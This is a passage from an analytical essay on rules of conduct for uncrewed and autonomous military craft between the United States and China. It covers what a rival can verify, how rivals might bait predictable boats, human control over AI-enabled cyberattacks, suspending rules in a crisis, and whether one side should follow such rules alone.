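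One proposed rule would require uncrewed craft to be unarmed in some areas. Shugart doubts that either government would accept permanent zones, so he suggests that one or both militaries announce zones when tension rises. This would be the most direct remedy for the clash at the reef, since unarmed boats can't exchange fire. Horowitz and Scharre consider a stricter version that keeps autonomous systems out of some areas altogether, possibly including other countries' exclusive economic zones. Including those zones would give Beijing part of what it has long wanted, and Washington would almost certainly refuse. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that the areas with the greatest risk are usually those whose ownership is disputed.

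The ban on nuclear weapons is the only promise in Shugart's plan that neither side could suspend, but he lists it among those a rival can't easily check. An expert he interviewed warned that it might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether a ship carries nuclear weapons. Governments could still comply, because they have good reason not to put a nuclear weapon on a boat that a rival's sailors could tow away. Russia has developed a nuclear-armed underwater drone, so it evidently judges that risk differently.

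### What a rival can check

Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, cites a distinction by UN experts between measures that deal with capabilities and those that deal with behaviour. For autonomous craft, behaviour is usually much easier to check, because a rival can watch what a boat does but can't read its code. The table is based mostly on the lists in Shugart's CNAS report.

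| What a rule might cover | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|
| Position, course and speed | Yes, with radar and cameras |
| Lights, markings and broadcasts | Yes, though they may be false |
| Conduct in everyday encounters | Yes |
| Whether the craft is armed | Sometimes, by looking at it |
| How many craft are in an area | Not easily, because many are small or built to avoid detection |
| Who owns or operates the craft | Not easily, because several countries may buy one model or hire contractors |
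| Whether a person or software is in control | No |
| The programmed rules for opening fire | Not until the craft fires, and perhaps not even then |

Boat B's 300-metre rule is in the last row. Country A couldn't verify a promise by country B to change it, but the two countries could agree on visible conduct that avoids triggering the rule, and country B wouldn't have to reveal it. At 30 knots, a boat covers a nautical mile in two minutes, roughly the time an officer might need to think. So the countries might agree that within a nautical mile of a rival's craft, no boat may head straight for it at more than 5 knots. Boat A would then take almost two minutes to go from 600 metres to 300, instead of 19 seconds. Even then, boat B wouldn't fire, because its rule applies only above 25 knots.

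Past conduct also provides some evidence about hidden software. If country A's boats obeyed the speed limit in 300 encounters in a row, country B could be about 95 percent confident that they break it in less than 1 percent of encounters. That holds only if the encounters were similar and the software stayed the same, so an update could make the record useless. Country B would also learn little from 300 calm encounters about how the boats respond to being rammed.

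A navy could also mark its craft to show how autonomous they are. Horowitz and Scharre mention paint, lights, flags and radio broadcasts. The collision regulations let governments add signal lights for their warships, so a navy might be able to start without waiting for the IMO. But a navy could send a false signal, and levels of autonomy are hard to define. Even the people using a weapon can misjudge its autonomy. In 2003, the American officer didn't realise that his Patriot battery was in automatic mode. Shugart's approach of applying the same rules to remotely operated and autonomous craft seems better, since an approaching captain mainly needs to know what the boat will do next.

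China may also prefer monitoring from a distance to inspections. A study by Tong Zhao, which Shugart cites, found that China tends to think verification favours the stronger side. Some Chinese experts believe the United States misused arms inspections against the Soviet Union. Navies can check a speed limit without inspectors, using the radar they already have.

### Baiting a predictable boat

A rival that knows the rules can exploit them. If every uncrewed boat had to turn away when another came within 500 metres, country B could break the rule and clear the reef by driving its boats at country A's. A shoot-second posture has a similar weakness. If the *Jamaran*'s crew had known that an armed Saildrone would never fire first, they could have lifted it out of the Red Sea just as easily as an unarmed one.

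Crewed ships already face this problem, because anyone can read the collision regulations. When a captain crosses another ship's bow to force it aside, the other ship's navy films the encounter, complains and sends another ship the next day. It could do the same after an incident with an uncrewed boat. A navy also needs to publish only how its boats behave before an attack, and can keep their response to an attack secret.

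The wording of a rule can also reduce the reward for baiting. If the boats had to stop rather than turn away, country B would gain much less by charging, because boat A would still be at the reef. A rival willing to ram the boat could still remove it, so a navy that adopts such rules should expect to lose a few boats. Such losses may be acceptable for cheap patrol boats, but probably not for large vessels carrying missiles.

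### Protection for spying

Zhou Bo's complaint that rules of behaviour protect American spying applies even more strongly to uncrewed craft. Chinese crews can jam a surveillance drone's control link without breaking an explicit rule in the 2014 memorandum, and it may not stop them from picking up a glider. Under Shugart's amendments, China would agree to stop both practices. The United States would benefit more at first because it patrols more.

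China would get the same protection for its own drones, and there is some sign of Chinese interest. Horowitz and Scharre note that Zhou himself wrote in favour of confidence-building measures with the United States in February 2020, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

Negotiators could reach a deal more easily if they dealt with weapons and surveillance separately. Rules on speed, distance and opening fire would protect Chinese sailors at least as much as American drones, without settling the dispute over spying. A ban on jamming or seizing drones could come later. The United States might have to offer something in return, such as notice of where its armed craft will operate.

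### Cyber operations

Traffic rules at sea work because two captains can see each other and tell which of them should give way. A program that breaks into a network, however, would fail if it identified itself. The defenders may detect the intrusion but be unable to tell whether it is spying or the start of an attack.

Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang's proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) therefore focus on who may order an attack and which targets are forbidden. Sisson would require a person to authorise any AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from independently attacking nuclear command systems or deciding to use nuclear weapons. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times.

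Jiang's military hotline would be the cyber equivalent of a lost-control signal. It might develop from the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up that month, according to the American summary quoted by Lonergan.

Both authors rely on human control, which an outsider can't observe. Jiang worries that the two governments could use the same words for very different levels of machine autonomy, so he wants them to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. A shared definition would make it harder to excuse a breach, but it wouldn't help anyone detect one. After an attack, country B would still have only country A's word on whether an officer had approved it.

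A rule about targets is easier to apply. If any attack on a nuclear command system counted as a breach, whoever or whatever ordered it, country A couldn't blame its software and would have a strong reason to keep its autonomous tools well away from such systems. Investigators would still have to trace the attack, which can take days, and intelligence agencies would resist any wording that also forbade spying. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared.

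A government could take one useful step unilaterally by requiring a person to approve anything its defensive software does beyond its own network.

### When a crisis comes

Rules that either side can suspend at any time may be abandoned when they are most needed. Shugart accepts this. His exercise suggested that governments might set such rules aside in a severe crisis, and he expects limits on lethal autonomy to collapse in a large war. Horowitz and Scharre give an example from the First World War. Submarines couldn't follow prize law without surfacing, which exposed them to attack, so navies stopped following the rules and sank ships without warning.

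But the right to suspend a rule can also make governments more willing to accept it. Puscas observes that making such measures voluntary has sometimes encouraged states to join and comply.

A public suspension would also give captains some warning to keep further away, but a rival might take the same warning as a sign that an attack was coming. Requiring a day's notice would give both sides time to pull their boats back from the reef. It would also show whether a government valued the rules enough to accept a short delay. A government that expected the first salvo to decide a battle would probably refuse.

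### Following the rules alone

Shugart claims that the United States should follow such rules even if China rejects them. He argues that American craft would probably behave this way anyway and would at least not add to the confusion, points that came up in his exercise. Breaking Defense also reports his argument that an early declaration would set the terms of the debate and put pressure on Beijing. The article compares the policy to careful driving, which lowers a driver's risk even when others are reckless.

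If only one country follows the rules, how much the risk falls depends on whether one side's bad behaviour is enough to cause an incident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country's boats independently do something dangerous in 10 percent of encounters. Country A's boats then start following the rules perfectly, while country B's either carry on as before or become twice as aggressive because they expect no resistance.

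| Chance of an incident per encounter | Neither follows the rules | Only A does | Only A does, and B becomes more aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous act is enough, as in many collisions | 19% | 10% | 20% |
| It takes a dangerous act by each side | 1% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, careful behaviour by one side nearly halves the number of incidents, but the benefit disappears if the rival responds by taking more risks. In the second row, one careful side is enough to prevent an incident, whatever the rival does. The clash at the reef belongs in the second row because it required both boat A's charge and boat B's readiness to fire. Shugart's claim is therefore strongest for unintended exchanges of fire between working systems, and weaker for collisions and malfunctions.

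His argument about pressure on Beijing is less convincing. He concedes in War on the Rocks that an American declaration might make China more suspicious. China also tends to prefer multilateral arrangements for verification. A text from the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, the forum that produced the Code, might be easier for Beijing to accept than one Washington drafted with its allies.

If the United States would give up little because its boats would have behaved the same way without a declaration, the declaration itself doesn't make them any safer. It helps only because other navies then know what to expect. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to announcing that you will drive on the right and suggesting that everyone else do the same. The announcement works without trust or penalties as long as nobody wants a crash, but it doesn't restrain a government that finds the danger useful.

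Some of the proposed rules also require the other side's cooperation. A navy can on its own slow its boats down, keep them from firing first, announce when it has lost control of one and send them out unarmed, but it can't stop a rival from jamming or seizing them. A shared radio frequency is also useless if the other side isn't listening. A navy that begins alone would therefore still have something to gain from negotiating.
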